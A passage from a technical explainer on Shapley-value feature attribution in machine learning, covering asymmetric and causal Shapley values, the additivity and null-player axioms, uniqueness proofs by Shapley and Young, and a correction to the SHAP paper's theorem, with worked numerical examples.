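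Suppose the network computes (x1·x2)·x3. The last step multiplies two numbers, so half the credit goes to x3 and half to the product x1·x2. The earlier step splits the product's half equally between x1 and x2, so the final shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network computes x1·(x2·x3) instead, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The two networks return the same output for every input, yet the feature multiplied last gets twice as much credit as either of the others.

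The shares still add up to 1. For this product, dividing by layers gives the same result as averaging over four of the six orders of arrival (1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1). Feature 3 never arrives between the other two. Swapping features 2 and 3 in 1-2-3 gives 1-3-2, which is not one of the four, so the pairing in the proof fails.

### When one feature causes the other

Deep SHAP drops orders as a side effect of how it computes, while Frye and colleagues drop them on purpose, arguing that equal treatment can hide what people know about causes. If two features fully determine each other, the conditional value function makes them substitutes, so they get equal credit. Someone who knows which feature is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit.

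Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weights on orders with weights w(π) that are non-negative and sum to 1:

φi = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · [v(Pre(i, π) ∪ i) − v(Pre(i, π))]

Any such weights preserve efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, and only substitutability is lost. To favor root causes, Frye and colleagues give equal weight to all orders in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to the rest. To favor immediate causes, they reverse the rule.

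In the running example with its original distribution, where the features agree in 80% of cases, the conditional game has v(∅) = 9.4, v(1) = 18, v(2) = 16.8 and v(12) = 20. The Shapley values are 5.9 and 4.7. If feature 1 causes feature 2, only the order with feature 1 first remains, and the attributions become 18 − 9.4 = 8.6 and 20 − 18 = 2. Feature 1 now gets credit for all the information it carries about feature 2, and feature 2 gets credit only for what it adds to that.

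The same restriction has the opposite of its intended effect with the marginal value function, where v(1) = 15. Putting feature 1 first lowers its attribution from 6.8 to 5.6, because it loses its share of the interaction and gains nothing from its link with feature 2. Frye and colleagues therefore use the conditional version throughout.

They tested the method on census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features in the ordering, which include education, occupation and marital status. Averaged over many people, sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so the ordinary Shapley value divided much of its credit among them.

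The reverse order can serve as a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions in which men and women tended to apply to different departments. In one set, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, but admission rates were similar in both. With department placed before gender, gender received essentially no credit in the set without referrals and a clearly positive amount in the other. Ordinary Shapley values can't be used to make this distinction because they generally give gender some credit in both sets.

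A medical case shows how much the choice can matter. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) predicted relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer from gene data, tumor stage, age, gender and tumor site. They scored the model by its C-index, the share of patient pairs that it ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance. When they removed the genes and refitted the model, the C-index fell only from 0.754 to 0.731. But genes affect survival partly through tumor stage, so they allowed only orders in which genes precede stage. With genes G, stage D and one other feature C, those orders are G-D-C, G-C-D and C-G-D.

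| Share of the C-index | Shapley | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumor stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumor site | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Total | 0.754 | 0.754 |

Restricting the feature orders can also save computation. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies data in which one feature influences all the others and the features have no other links. With such data, exact Shapley values are intractable even for trivial models, but asymmetric values that follow the causal direction are feasible to compute for models such as decision trees.

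### Priorities that are a matter of degree

Asymmetric values based on a causal order either allow a feature ordering or forbid it. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a positive weight for each feature to these strict rules. The method builds an ordering from last to first. At each step, it chooses among the remaining features that the rules allow to come last, favoring them in proportion to their weights. A correction factor makes all permitted orderings equally likely when the weights are equal. Earlier weighted versions worked only if the features formed successive layers, but this one accepts any set of precedence rules without cycles.

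Suppose there are no rules in the running example, and features 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 3. Feature 2 then comes last with probability 3/4. In the conditional game, feature 1 gets 0.75·8.6 + 0.25·3.2 = 7.25 and feature 2 gets 3.35. This split lies between the Shapley values and the strictly causal answer.

Varying the weights also shows how fragile an attribution is. On the same census data, Lee, Liu and colleagues varied the weight of one feature at a time. Age, sex and race received less credit as they moved later, while native country, relationship and occupation received more. Replacing the rule that four demographic features come first with a more detailed causal graph changed the attributions noticeably, though the model and the value function stayed the same. Changing a single link in the detailed graph usually moved the attributions by less than 5%, but a few links had a much larger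 effect.

In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) allow orders that break the precedence rules but make them less likely. Each claim that i should precede j has a strength, and when the individual weights are equal, an order's probability is proportional to exp(−β·V), where V is the total strength of the claims it violates. At β = 0 this is the Shapley value, and as β grows it approaches the strict version. With one claim of strength 1 and β = 1.1, an order that violates the claim is about a third as likely as one that respects it. Because no order is ruled out, the claims may even contradict each other in a circle, as majority preferences sometimes do. There is no correct β, so they recommend reporting the attributions across a range of values.

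### Who knows the causes?

All this requires causal knowledge that users often lack. Frye and colleagues stress that partial knowledge is enough, but warn that wrong causal information would cancel the benefit. Martin and Haufe (2026), who propose their own causal method in *cc-Shapley*, concede that a valid causal graph is hard to obtain and often takes expert knowledge. The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric values, but the user still has to supply at least a partial causal ordering.

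Sometimes the order is beyond dispute. Age comes before education, and in a time series earlier measurements come before later ones. In other cases, a mistaken order can seriously distort the attributions. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features equals 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we declare that feature 1 precedes feature 2, through a causal link so weak that it has no effect, the asymmetric values become 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2.

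Heskes and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge should go into the value function rather than the weights on the orders. Their value function is the average output when someone *sets* the features in S to their values, instead of observing them. Absent features change only if the features in S cause them. All orders keep equal weight, so substitutability holds. If feature 1 causes feature 2 in the running example, setting x1 = 1 makes x2 = 1 in 80% of cases, so v(1) = 18 as before. Setting x2 = 1 has no effect on x1, so v(2) drops to 12.

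| What links the features | Asymmetric values, conditional game | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 causes 2 | 8.6 and 2.0 | 8.3 and 2.3 |
| 2 causes 1 | 3.2 and 7.4 | 4.4 and 6.2 |
| A hidden common cause | 5.9 and 4.7 | 6.8 and 3.8 |

In the first row the two methods nearly agree, so one can credit a cause for its effects without giving up equal treatment. But causal Shapley values need even more information, because the user must also say whether the features share a hidden common cause. The model, the prediction and the joint distribution of the features are the same in every row, so no amount of data on these two features alone could show which row is right.

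## Additivity, or how the attributions of combined models relate

Efficiency and substitutability each concern a single game. Additivity, the third axiom, relates attributions across games that have the same players. The sum of two games v and w gives each coalition the total of its two values, (v + w)(S) = v(S) + w(S), and additivity requires

φi(v + w) = φi(v) + φi(w)

Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums, so φi(a·v + b·w) = a·φi(v) + b·φi(w) for any numbers a and b. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) states this property for any number of games, each with its own coefficient.

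The proof takes one step. In the game a·v + b·w, feature i's marginal contribution to S is

a·[v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] + b·[w(S ∪ i) − w(S)]

The Shapley value averages these contributions with weights that depend only on the number of players and the size of S. The weights are the same for every game with n players, so averaging the combined contributions gives the same result as combining the two games' averages in the same way. Any weights fixed in advance make the value linear, so the Banzhaf value and asymmetric Shapley values are linear too. WeightedSHAP generally isn't, because it chooses its weights separately for each prediction.

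The running example, 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 6·x1·x2, is the sum of a linear part and an interaction, and additivity lets us explain each separately.

| Value function | 10·x1 + 4·x2 | 6·x1·x2 | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, reference (0, 0) | 10 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 13 and 7 |
| Marginal | 5 and 2 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 6.8 and 3.8 |
| Conditional | 4.1 and 2.9 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 5.9 and 4.7 |

The split also shows that the marginal and conditional attributions differ only in the linear part, where the conditional value function gives each feature some credit for the information it carries about the other. They agree on the interaction because the two features are substitutes in both games and have the same 3.6 points to share.

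### Explaining a forest one tree at a time

A random forest predicts by averaging the outputs of many decision trees. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* points out that additivity lets us compute a feature's attribution in each tree and average the results to get its attribution in the forest.

Suppose a forest averages the outputs of two trees, and the input is (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). Tree A returns 12 if x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise, so its attributions are 12 and 0. Tree B returns 8 if both features equal 1 and 0 otherwise, so its attributions are 4 and 4. Averaging the two trees' attributions gives 8 and 2. Computing the attributions directly from the forest's game, v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 6, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 10, gives the same values.

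With many features, this saves a huge amount of computation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which describes SHAP's fast method for tree models, includes a model that predicts mortality from 79 features by adding up the outputs of 6,765 trees, each at most four levels deep. Seventy-nine features form about 6·10²³ coalitions, far too many to evaluate. But a tree of depth four has at most 15 splits, so it uses at most 15 features, which form at most 32,768 coalitions. With the baseline or marginal value function, the remaining features are null players in that tree's game and can be left out. SHAP's method is much faster than evaluating all these coalitions, but it also handles the trees separately and adds up the results.

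Linearity also explains why the marginal attributions in the running example were averages of baseline attributions. Merrick and Taly prove this in general by observing that the marginal game is a weighted average of baseline games, one for each reference.

Additivity also helps explain models with several outputs. Suppose a classifier computes one score for "cat" and another for "dog". To explain why "cat" scored higher, we can subtract each feature's attribution for the dog score from its attribution for the cat score. This follows from linearity, with coefficients 1 and −1. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) applies efficiency and additivity to the whole list of outputs at once. According to the paper, relaxing these axioms could allow rules that mix the outputs, but would mean giving up Shapley's characterization.

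### Products, probabilities and absolute values

Additivity covers only sums and weighted averages of models, so it doesn't apply when insurers multiply a predicted number of claims by a predicted cost per claim, as they often do. Suppose a driver's age raises the expected number of claims from 0.1 to 0.2, and the value of the car raises the expected cost of a claim from $1,000 to $3,000. The predicted annual cost goes from $100 to $600. It would be $200 with only the age known and $300 with only the car's value known. Age therefore adds $100 if it is considered first and $300 if it is considered second, so its attribution is the average, $200. The car's value gets the remaining $300. Multiplying each feature's attributions in the two separate models would give zero for both features, because age has no effect on the cost model and the car's value has none on the claims model.

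Applying a nonlinear function to a sum causes the same problem. Gradient-boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, so the trees' attributions add up only on that scale. In the earlier example with log-odds 6·x1 + 2·x2, treating the two terms as separate models and converting each to a probability gives attributions of 0.498 and 0.381, instead of the correct 0.308 and 0.191. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a nonlinear transformation, and uses an approximation. A random forest avoids the problem if it averages its trees' probabilities, but not if it reports only the majority vote.

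Taking absolute values also breaks additivity, which matters for charts of global importance because they usually show a feature's average absolute attribution over many cases. If a feature's attribution is 5 in one tree and −5 in another for every case, its importance is 5 in each tree but 0 in a forest made of the two.

### From sums of games to sums of models

Shapley's axiom is about adding games, while the examples above added models. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another textbook chapter, states directly for models that if f = g + h, the Shapley values for f are the sums of those for g and h. This follows from the axiom only if the game built from g + h is the sum of the games built from g and h.

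For the three usual value functions, it is. In the baseline version, v(S) is the model's output at one particular input, and the output of g + h there is the sum of the two outputs. The marginal and conditional versions take expected values, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the features are correlated:

E[g(X) + h(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[g(X) | X_S = x_S] + E[h(X) | X_S = x_S]

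For additivity to carry over from games to models, both models must have the same input, the same reference or data distribution, and the same set of features as players. Unlike substitutability, it needs no further conditions on the data.

With some other value functions, the attributions for two models don't add up to the attributions for their sum. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe games that divide the variance of a model's output, where v(S) is the variance of the best guess from the features in S. A model f and its negative, −f, have the same variance game, so each feature gets the same attribution in both. But the sum of the two models is always zero, so it has no variance to divide. The additivity axiom still holds for the games, but variance is not linear in f, so we can't use the axiom to get the attributions for the sum of the models.

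### The disputed example

Sundararajan and Najmi nevertheless claim that conditional SHAP violates linearity. Their example has two features, x and y, and three possible cases, the first of which is very rare.

| Probability | x | y | y² | x as a model | y² + x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The prediction to be explained is the one for (5, 5). As ε approaches zero, the average outputs of y², x and their sum approach 2.5, 1 and 3.5. If y² is treated as a model with y as its only feature, y gets an attribution of 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. In the model x, y gets zero because it does not appear there. Linearity would then require y to get 22.5 in the sum. But knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify the case, so v(x) = v(y) = v(x, y) = 30 for the sum, and each feature gets (30 − 3.5)/2 = 13.25.

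The comparison changes the set of players, because it treats each separate model as a one-feature game and their sum as a two-feature game. If both features are players in all three games, either one alone identifies the case, so they always share the total equally.

| Model | Base value | Prediction | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 2.5 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 3.5 | 30 | 13.25 | 13.25 |

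Now 11.25 + 2 = 13.25, as linearity requires. The sums also match before the limit is taken, because for any ε between 0 and 1 all the attributions in the table are multiplied by 1 − ε. Sundararajan and Najmi use the two-feature version of y² in the example just before this one, where they object that x receives 11.25 from a model that does not use it.

They also report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data for an ensemble of just two trees of depth two. The equation for conditional expectations rules out such failures if all ten features are players in both trees' games and the averages run over the same patients. Most likely, they scored each tree on only the features it uses.

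The example does show that explaining each tree with only the features it uses, and then adding the results, can give the wrong attributions. This shortcut gives 4 for x and 22.5 for y instead of 13.25 each. Both pairs add up to 26.5, so checking efficiency would not reveal the mistake. With the marginal value function, the shortcut gives the same attributions as explaining the sum directly, 4 and 22.5, because a feature that a model does not use has no effect on the other features' credit.

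With the conditional value function, we therefore have to decide which features count as players, even among those the model never uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this by adding an exact copy of one feature. In the running example, the conditional attributions are 5.9 and 4.7. If we add a copy of feature 2 as a player, feature 1 drops to 5.0, and feature 2 and its copy get 2.8 each. Their total of 5.6 is more than feature 2 had alone, although the predictions are the same.

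### Why should anyone accept additivity?

Additivity is harder to defend on grounds of fairness than the other axioms. For a company with two divisions, it requires an employee's share of the combined profit to equal the sum of that employee's shares of each division's profit. It isn't obvious why a fair split must work this way. Kumar and colleagues don't find the sum of two games especially meaningful. They quote a 1994 textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

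The first complaint is weaker for machine learning, since forests and boosted trees are sums of models. Kumar and colleagues also show what can happen without the axiom. A rule that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among everyone else satisfies efficiency, substitutability and the null-player axiom. For the model 10·x1 + 4·x2 with reference (0, 0), this rule gives each feature 7. Additivity excludes the rule, because it gives feature 1 all 10 points of 10·x1 and feature 2 all 4 points of 4·x2, so the attributions for the combined model would have to be 10 and 4.

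They object, however, that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some models with interactions. If a model multiplies d independent features whose averages are all zero, every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its value. For the input (20, 5, 0.1), the product is 10 and each feature gets 3.33. This equal split follows from efficiency and substitutability alone, because the game is zero until all the features are present. Additivity then imposes the same split wherever the product appears as a term in a larger model.

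In the running example, additivity rules out dividing all 20 points in proportion to what each feature achieves alone. That ratio, 10 to 4, would give the features 14.3 and 5.7 points, so most of the six interaction points would go to feature 1. But in a model consisting only of the interaction, the features are substitutes and must get 3 each. Under additivity, adding the terms 10·x1 and 4·x2 can't change that split.

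### Averaging over submodels when the goal is to choose one

In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) say that efficiency and additivity make Shapley values a model-averaging procedure. They argue that averaging can be wrong for someone who wants to pick a small set of useful features.

For example, suppose three passengers share a taxi along a single route. The fare is $3 to the first passenger's home, $7 to the second's and $10 to the third's, and a coalition's value is the fare to its farthest home. This game is the sum of three games, one for each leg of the trip. All three passengers split the $3 for the first leg equally, the last two split the $4 for the second leg, and the third passenger pays the final $3 alone. By additivity, each passenger's Shapley value is the sum of their shares across the legs, which gives $1, $3 and $6.

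This split makes sense for a fare, but it is harder to justify when the players are features and the values measure how well a model performs with them. Feature 3 alone achieves the full 10, so the other two are superfluous, yet together they receive 40% of the credit. Fryer and colleagues reproduced this with simulated data in which the outcome is the largest of three random features, plus noise. The features had means of 5, 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the third was practically always the largest. They measured performance by the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. Feature 3 alone scored 546, as did all three together, but the Shapley values were 70, 151 and 325 for features 1, 2 and 3.

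A feature-selection rule might credit each feature only with what it adds to the best submodel, which would give 0, 0 and 10 in the taxi game. Such a rule cannot be additive in general, because the best submodel for a sum of two games need not be the best for either game. An attribution rule that is additive and respects scaling must be a weighted sum of the coalition values, with the same weights in every game, so it cannot give more weight to whichever coalition is best.

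Fryer and colleagues also tested SHAP itself as a way to select features. They simulated an outcome equal to the sum of three features plus noise, and added a fourth feature, Z, equal to the same sum plus separate noise. Z is the best single predictor but adds nothing once the other three are known. They trained an XGBoost model on a million cases and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. Z ranked first at 1.4, and the other three scored 1.1 each, so choosing the top three would keep Z and drop one of the features used to generate the outcome.

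The mistake here may come from using a description of one model to choose features for the next, rather than from averaging over submodels. If the trained trees rely heavily on Z, SHAP describes them correctly. A related method, SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss, or prediction error. It gave Z a score of 1 and the others 4 each. SAGE relies on the same four axioms, so the different ranking comes from the choice of game.

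## The null-player axiom and the proof that only one rule fits

A rule that gives every feature the same share of the total, whatever it contributes, satisfies efficiency, substitutability and additivity. The fourth axiom excludes it. The null-player axiom has the condition

v(S ∪ i) = v(S) for every S without i

and requires φi = 0 for any feature i that meets it.

The Shapley value satisfies this axiom because it averages a feature's marginal contributions, and a null player's marginal contributions are all zero. Their average is zero whatever the weights, so the Banzhaf value satisfies the axiom too. A feature that is not a null player can also get an attribution of zero. In the model 2·x1 + 5·x2 − 4·x1·x2, with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), feature 1 raises the output by 2 if it is added first and lowers it by 2 if it is added second, so its average contribution is zero.

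### Shapley's proof

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms in every game. The Shapley value satisfies all four, so the proof must show that no other rule does. Sarpong and Commey outline a short proof that breaks a game into pieces so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each piece's value among the players.

Each piece is a unanimity game u_T, which gives a coalition the value 1 if it contains every player in the group T, and 0 otherwise. The model x2·x3·x4 produces such a game if each input is 1 and each reference value is 0, because the output is 0 unless all three features are present.

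The first step is to write the game v as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a coefficient c(T). Assume for now that v(∅) = 0. Start with the single players and set c(i) = v(i). Then work up through pairs, triples and so on, giving each group the part of its value that the smaller groups inside it don't account for:

c(T) = v(T) − sum of c(R) over all smaller nonempty groups R inside T

For any coalition S, the coefficients of the groups inside S then add up to v(S), so the sum reproduces the game. No other coefficients would work, because v(T) and the coefficients of the smaller groups inside T determine the coefficient of each group T in turn. Feys (2026) uses their standard name, Harsanyi dividends, in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*. In the running example with reference (0, 0), they equal the model's coefficients, which are 10 for feature 1, 4 for feature 2 and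 6 for the pair.

The next step is to divide a single piece, c(T)·u_T, among the players. A player outside T never affects whether a coalition contains all of T, so this player is null and gets zero. Any two members i and j of T are substitutes, because for any coalition S containing neither, S ∪ i lacks j and S ∪ j lacks i, so both have value 0. The members of T must therefore get equal shares. By efficiency these shares sum to c(T), so each member gets c(T)/|T|.

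Finally, additivity requires a player's attribution in v to be the sum of its shares in the pieces:

φi = sum of c(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain i

The axioms determined every share along the way, so only one rule can satisfy them all, and the Shapley value does.

The taxi ride from the previous section, with fares of $3, $7 and $10, makes a good test.

| Group T | v(T) | c(T) | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passenger 3 |
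|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 2 | 7 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 10 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2, 3 | 10 | −7 | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

For instance, passengers 1 and 2 have a joint fare of $7, but their separate fares add up to $10, so the pair's coefficient is −3. The totals of $1, $3 and $6 match the earlier split by legs of the trip.

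If v(∅) is not zero, the game is the sum of a game that starts at zero and a constant game, in which every coalition has the value v(∅). Every player is null in the constant game and gets nothing from it, so the proof still works.

Without the null-player axiom, the other axioms still require equal shares within T and equal shares outside T, but they don't determine how much the players outside T get. Feys shows that efficiency, substitutability and linearity leave one free number for each group size from 1 to n − 1, so a rule for ten features would have nine free numbers.

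### Young's theorem

In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be uniquely characterized without additivity. His theorem, as stated in van Batenburg's thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, its attribution must be too. Young's version of symmetry concerns players exchanging names, but van Batenburg proves that it is equivalent to substitutability for any strongly monotonic rule.

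If a player has the same marginal contributions in both games, the condition holds in both directions, so the player's attributions in the two games must be equal. A player's attribution can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions.

This is enough to solve the running example without additivity. Deleting the term 4·x2 from 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 6·x1·x2 leaves feature 1's marginal contributions at 10 and 16, so feature 1 gets the same attribution in 10·x1 + 6·x1·x2. In this smaller model, feature 2 contributes 0 or 6, as it does in 6·x1·x2 alone. The two features are substitutes in 6·x1·x2 and get 3 each, so feature 2 also gets 3 in the smaller model. That leaves 13 of the smaller model's total of 16 for feature 1. Feature 1 therefore gets 13 in the full model, and feature 2 gets the remaining 7 of the total of 20.

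The same method works for any game. To find player i's attribution, we drop every unanimity game that does not involve i, which leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged and gives a sum of fewer unanimity games. For players who belong to every unanimity game in the sum, there is nothing to drop, but these players are substitutes, so they share equally what remains of the total after the other players' attributions.

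The null-player axiom also follows from Young's three axioms. In a game where every coalition has the value 0, all players are substitutes and their attributions sum to 0, so each gets 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as it has in this game, so it also gets 0. The argument needs symmetry, because efficiency alone would allow attributions of 5 and −5 in the zero game.

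### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee build on Young's theorem rather than Shapley's original one. They mark each feature of an input as present or missing, and state three properties:

- Local accuracy: this is their name for efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its attribution does not fall.

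Consistency is strong monotonicity applied to models. Dividing the total in proportion to what each feature achieves alone violates it. In the running example, this rule gave 14.3 points to feature 1. If the coefficient of x2 rises from 4 to 9, feature 1 still contributes 10 or 16 points, but its attribution falls to 13.2.

Missingness is much weaker than the null-player axiom, though the two look similar. It has no effect when an input has a value for every feature, as a row in a table usually does. For the model 10·x1 with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), feature 2 is a null player, but missingness would allow it any attribution because the feature is present. Lundberg and Lee include the property to adapt the game-theoretic proofs to their class of methods, and note that all six methods they compare already satisfy it.

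Later papers blur the distinction. In *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) use the name "missingness" for the requirement that a feature get zero if adding it never changes the expected prediction. That is the null-player axiom, yet they refer readers to the original SHAP paper for the proof. Sarpong and Commey use another condition, that a feature gets zero if its value equals its value in the reference input. With the baseline value function, such a feature is always a null player, but a null player's value can differ from the reference, as feature 2's does in the model 10·x1.

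### Why consistency does not make symmetry redundant

Young's theorem requires symmetry, so Lundberg and Lee were wrong to leave it out as redundant. Symmetry relates two features in the same model, which consistency doesn't do because it compares one feature's attributions in two models. Van Batenburg traces the error to a step in Lundberg and Lee's proof that exchanges features i and j. The step works only if swapping the features' names also swaps their attributions, which is what symmetry requires.

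His counterexample is a two-feature game with v(∅) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3. The model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 produces this game for the input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0). The rule removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in value. Removing feature 1 lowers the value from 3 to 1, and then removing feature 2 lowers it to 0, so the shares are 2 and 1. The features are substitutes, so the Shapley value gives them 1.5 each.

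The fixed-order rule still has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. Its shares sum to 3, and it gives zero to missing features. It is consistent because each share is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall if all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already published a counterexample of this kind in 2020. Their model is x1·x2·x3, and the input to be explained has all three features equal to 1. In the data distribution, each feature is independently 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. If the features are always added in the order 1, 2, 3, the third gets 1 − ε, nearly all of the total, while the Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3. A fixed order is the extreme case of an asymmetric Shapley value, and every asymmetric Shapley value with fixed weights has the same three properties.

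Without symmetry, even the null-player axiom can fail. For example, a rule could start from the Shapley values and, whenever features 1 and 2 are both present, add 5 to feature 1 and subtract 5 from feature 2. The total stays correct, missing features still get zero, and the constants cancel in any comparison between two models, so all three properties hold. But for the model 10·x1 with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the rule assigns 15 to feature 1 and −5 to feature 2, even though feature 2 is a null player.

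The error does not change any SHAP value, since the Shapley value satisfies symmetry. It only undermines the claim that the three properties uniquely determine the Shapley value, which Sarpong and Commey still repeated in 2026. KernelSHAP's regression still gives Shapley values, because van Batenburg proves this directly by solving the regression.

### The corrected theorem and the printed formula

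In van Batenburg's corrected theorem, the Shapley value is the only explanation that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. The restricted conditions involve only features present in the input. Without this restriction, symmetry can conflict with the other conditions. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 2 is missing, with v(∅) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 2. Missingness gives feature 2 zero, so unrestricted symmetry would give feature 1 zero as well, but local accuracy requires feature 1 to get 1.

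His proof turns the model into a game among the features that are present and applies Young's theorem. Because the theorem covers rules defined on all games, he also has to show that every game comes from some model. In his setup, as with the baseline value function, each coalition corresponds to one input of the model. He constructs a model that returns each coalition's value at the corresponding input and 0 everywhere else. This works as long as different coalitions correspond to different inputs.

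Van Batenburg also finds a fault in the formula that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's theorem. It multiplies v(S) − v(S without i), the contribution of i to a coalition S that already includes it, by the weight

|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

where M is the number of all features, including missing ones. This weight belongs to coalitions that don't include i. He gives an example with three features, of which only the first two are present. The empty coalition has the value 0, the coalition of features 1 and 2 has the value 2, and every other coalition has the value 1. The printed formula gives features 1 and 2 an attribution of 1/2 each instead of 1, so the total is 1 rather than 2. When all features are present, the formula even calls for the factorial of −1, which does not exist.

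The correct weight is (|S| − 1)! · (m − |S|)! / m!, where m counts only the features that are present. This looks like a notation error, since Lundberg and Lee state the Shapley formula correctly earlier in the paper, for Shapley regression values.

### Rules that give up an axiom

Each of Shapley's four axioms excludes rules that satisfy the other three. The table shows several such rules applied to the model x1 + 24·x2·x3·x4, with all inputs equal to 1 and all reference values equal to 0. The prediction is 25. The model ignores a fifth feature, which is therefore a null player.

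| Axiom dropped or weakened | Rule | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3 and 4 | Feature 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 1 | 8 each | 0 | 25 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 1 | 6 each | 0 | 19 |
| Substitutability | Fixed order, 1 to 5 | 1 | 0, 0 and 24 | 0 | 25 |
| Null player, weakened | Egalitarian Shapley value, ε = 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 each | 1 | 25 |
| Null player, dropped | Equal division | 5 | 5 each | 5 | 25 |
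| Additivity | ESENSC | −2 | 9 each | 0 | 25 |

Egalitarian Shapley values, which go back to work by Joosten in 1996, mix the Shapley value with equal division. With v(∅) = 0, the formula is

(1 − ε) · φi + ε · v(N)/n

A null player then gets a fraction ε of the average share. Feys proves that only this rule satisfies efficiency, substitutability, linearity and this weaker null-player axiom. For ε other than 1, the proof subtracts the equal-division part from any rule that satisfies these axioms and rescales the remainder. The result satisfies Shapley's four axioms, so it must be the Shapley value.

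Feys motivates the weaker axiom with members of a society who can't contribute but may still deserve a share. That reason doesn't apply to features. In the table, feature 5 gets one point of credit even though the model ignores it, and adding more such features would further reduce the credit given to the features the model uses.

*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. For n features it needs only 2n + 2 coalition values, which is 42 for 20 features instead of about a million. The rule first averages each feature's contributions when it arrives first and when it arrives last. It then corrects the total by adjusting every feature for which at least one of these contributions is nonzero by the same amount. In the example, feature 1 starts with 1 point and features 2, 3 and 4 with 12 each. The total is 37, which is 12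 too many, so each of the four loses 3.

ESENSC satisfies efficiency and the null-player axiom, and its formula gives substitutes equal credit. Since it differs from the Shapley value, Shapley's theorem implies that it must violate additivity, and Young's implies that it must violate strong monotonicity. The example shows both violations. For the model x1 alone, ESENSC gives feature 1 one point, and for 24·x2·x3·x4 alone it gives features 2, 3 and 4 eight points each. For the sum of the two models, it gives feature 1 −2 points and the other three 9 each. Feature 1's attribution falls from 1 to −2 even though, in both x1 and the sum, it raises the output by 1 whichever coalition it joins.

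Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that a player can get a negative attribution even if it never lowers a coalition's value. They replace the lost axioms with others, including a limit on how many coalition values a rule may use, and prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies them all for four or more features. ESENSC equals the Shapley value if there are no interactions among three or more features. In tests with neural networks and XGBoost on California house prices, it stayed close to exact SHAP values. But because it skips coalitions of intermediate size, it can miss an effect entirely. For x1·x2·(1 − x3), again with inputs of 1 and references of 0, it gives all three features zero, while the Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3.

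### The theorem takes the game as given

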